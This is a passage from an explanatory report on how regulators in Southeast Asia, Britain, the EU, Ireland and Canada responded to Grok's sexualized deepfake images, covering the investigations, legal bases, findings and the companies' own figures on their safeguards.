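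The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools that officials considered a danger to children. That promise seemed to go further than X's announcement, which restricted what people could ask for but did not withdraw any tool. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures. Indonesia lifted its block conditionally on 1 February, after X sent the communications ministry a letter listing steps against misuse. There is no sign that any of the three has blocked Grok again.

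Malaysia restored access to Grok on the day of the attorneys general's letter, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Malaysia was deciding whether to keep blocking the whole service nationwide, and could restore the block at short notice, while the attorneys general only had to decide whether to ask xAI for further changes. Pornography is also illegal in Malaysia and Indonesia, so X's geoblock should have covered more there than in most US states.

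Still, none of the three governments seems to have published a test of Grok, so their decisions are weak evidence that the filters worked.

### Ofcom's qualified welcome

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January it called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but said the investigation would continue. Ofcom relied on what X "has said" about the @Grok account, much as the attorneys general did.

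On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made by standalone Grok, because Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates content that users share with each other or find through a search. If a chatbot makes an image for one person without searching the web, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then it requires the provider to keep children from seeing it. Testers were getting many of their images from standalone Grok in those weeks, so Ofcom's investigation left out much of what worried the attorneys general.

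British law comes closer than most American statutes to the attorneys general's definition of an intimate image. It includes images of people whose breasts, buttocks or genitals are covered only by underwear or show through transparent clothing, although it is less clear how it treats an ordinary bikini. Sharing such an image without consent was already a crime in January. Creating or requesting one without consent became a crime on 6 February, a few weeks later than the government had first indicated.

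Ofcom partly agrees with Musk on geography. It says platforms must protect people in Britain but need not restrict what people elsewhere can see. However, it considers what British users encounter as well as what they make, so X would also have to stop them from seeing illegal images that @Grok posted at the request of someone abroad.

Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) reports that Ofcom then planned its own tests of X and Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom has not published the results.

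The only fault Ofcom has disclosed is that some age-restricted pornography on X was open to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of its case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, although The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) presented the news as "new restrictions" on Grok.

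Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that X's promises to Ofcom in May about hate and terrorist content are separate from the Grok investigation. Ofcom has made no provisional finding on Grok.

### X's missing risk assessment

The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised". It is also investigating whether X sent it the required risk assessment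 before adding Grok's functions.

The European Commission pursued X because it had no direct leverage over Grok at the time, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. The EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force, but X was already subject to the Digital Services Act. Heise reports that X had made no risk assessment before integrating Grok.

The January changes matter less if X had a duty to assess Grok before launching it, because a filter added afterward cannot undo the breach, though it might reduce the fine. American consumer law has no general equivalent of this duty, so the attorneys general had to base their argument on the harm that followed.

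Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. X Corp. itself provides the chatbot tab, so the argument that another company runs the @Grok account would not explain why the reports omit the tab.

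Vergnolle also cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is a small team for a product with tens of millions of users, which supports the attorneys general's call for more resources. However, the figure is for 2025, and xAI may have hired more people since.

By 3 December the Commission had announced no preliminary findings on Grok, which isn't unusually slow. The preliminary findings it published that day on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram came from proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An EU ban on AI nudify tools also took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is the best answer when regulators could enforce the existing ones more vigorously, and she warns that the Commission is under heavy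 American pressure to hold back.

### The British and Irish privacy inquiries

Data-protection law gives regulators another way to act, because a photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data whether or not she has an account. The law can also apply to standalone Grok, which Ofcom could not fully investigate.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the ICO is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used people's data lawfully, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful altered images.

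Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead privacy regulator in the EU because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, began its own inquiry later that month. It is checking X's compliance with four articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which cover the basic principles for handling data, the legal grounds for using it, designing products to protect privacy, and assessing risky uses beforehand. Neither regulator has announced an outcome.

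### Canada's finding

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, is the only one of these authorities to have published a full judgment of the January measures. He opened his investigation on 15 January and reported on 11 June that both companies had broken Canada's private-sector privacy law.

Dufresne reasoned that a realistic fake of an identifiable woman is personal information about her, even though what it shows is false. A company therefore needs her express consent to make a sexualized one, and X Corp. and xAI had no way to get that consent. They replied that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that they use Grok for personal or artistic purposes. Dufresne rejected this because the companies collect the photographs and run the tool as a business.

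He accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a social network or in a chatbot. But he did not think this excused the companies, since they had chosen to release the tool. If they could not check consent, he thought they needed safeguards that would reliably stop the images. That seems right and is close to what the attorneys general wanted.

Dufresne also found that the companies had prepared badly. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Grok's older image generator, but it did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after the launch. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it regarded as another way to reach the same tools. xAI overlooked that @Grok publishes the pictures it generates. It had also rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

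He judged the response to the surge insufficient because the technical measures came too slowly and people could still make and share the images on X afterward.

His first recommendation was to suspend Grok Imagine on every product until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, saying that a suspension was not warranted, but committed to his other four recommendations:

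- A formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products, with an update within six months.
- A yearly outside audit covering standalone Grok, @Grok and Grok on X.
- Documents within six months showing that they regularly look for deepfakes that have got past the safeguards.
- A progress report within three months on clearer warnings to users and on better testing before release.

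The companies also promised quarterly reports on their safeguards and on how well they remove images and handle complaints. These commitments are far more specific than anything xAI has said publicly to the attorneys general. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December, and so far neither the companies nor the commissioner has published a quarterly report or an audit.

Dufresne relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, and he describes no tests of Grok by his own staff. His finding that the complaint was "not resolved" therefore means the companies had not shown that their safeguards were effective, and it does not establish how often those safeguards failed. He also noticed that when he asked for evidence of what the new measures had achieved, the companies described what the measures "will" or "aim to" achieve.

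### What each authority could do

Dufresne could not fine the companies or order them to suspend the tool. His leverage came from investigating and publishing his findings, while other authorities could go further. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he called for stronger powers to make xAI comply.

| Authority | Main powers | Latest known position |
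|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Block Grok | Blocks lifted by 1 February |
| Ofcom | Demand information; fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; ask a court to cut off payments, advertising or access | Investigation open |
| European Commission | Demand documents and risk assessments; fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Investigation open |
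| British and Irish data-protection authorities | Demand information; order changes; fine up to about 4% of worldwide turnover | Inquiries open |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigate, recommend and publish | Breach found; safeguards under review |

None of these investigations has led to a fine over Grok's images. But Ofcom can fine a company just for ignoring a binding request for information, whereas the attorneys general's letter was not legally binding.

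A Dutch court banned Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images after Offlimits sued, and the Brazilian authorities that had tested Grok ordered X to block sexualized deepfakes immediately. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February in an investigation that had begun with other suspicions about X. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend. The prosecutors suspect him of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. They have not proved this, but if they did, the attorneys general's charge that Grok encouraged abuse "by design" would look much stronger.

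### The companies' own figures

In March, X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its changes had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half.

X Corp. said it had halved violations of its rules, a surprisingly modest claim given that AI Forensics had measured a roughly fivefold fall in the share of @Grok's public pictures that showed people in minimal attire. The two figures may measure different things, since many bikini pictures may not have broken X Corp.'s rules. X Corp. may also have compared different dates, or found more violations because it was looking harder. Dufresne objected that X Corp. did not say what total it had halved, so nobody can work out how many violating images remained.

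Even so, a company defending itself to a regulator has little reason to understate its success. If xAI's figure is roughly right, the attorneys general were correct that the measures had reduced the problem but not solved it. xAI gave the commissioner no figures on whether its changes had worked in standalone Grok, where many of the later tests succeeded.
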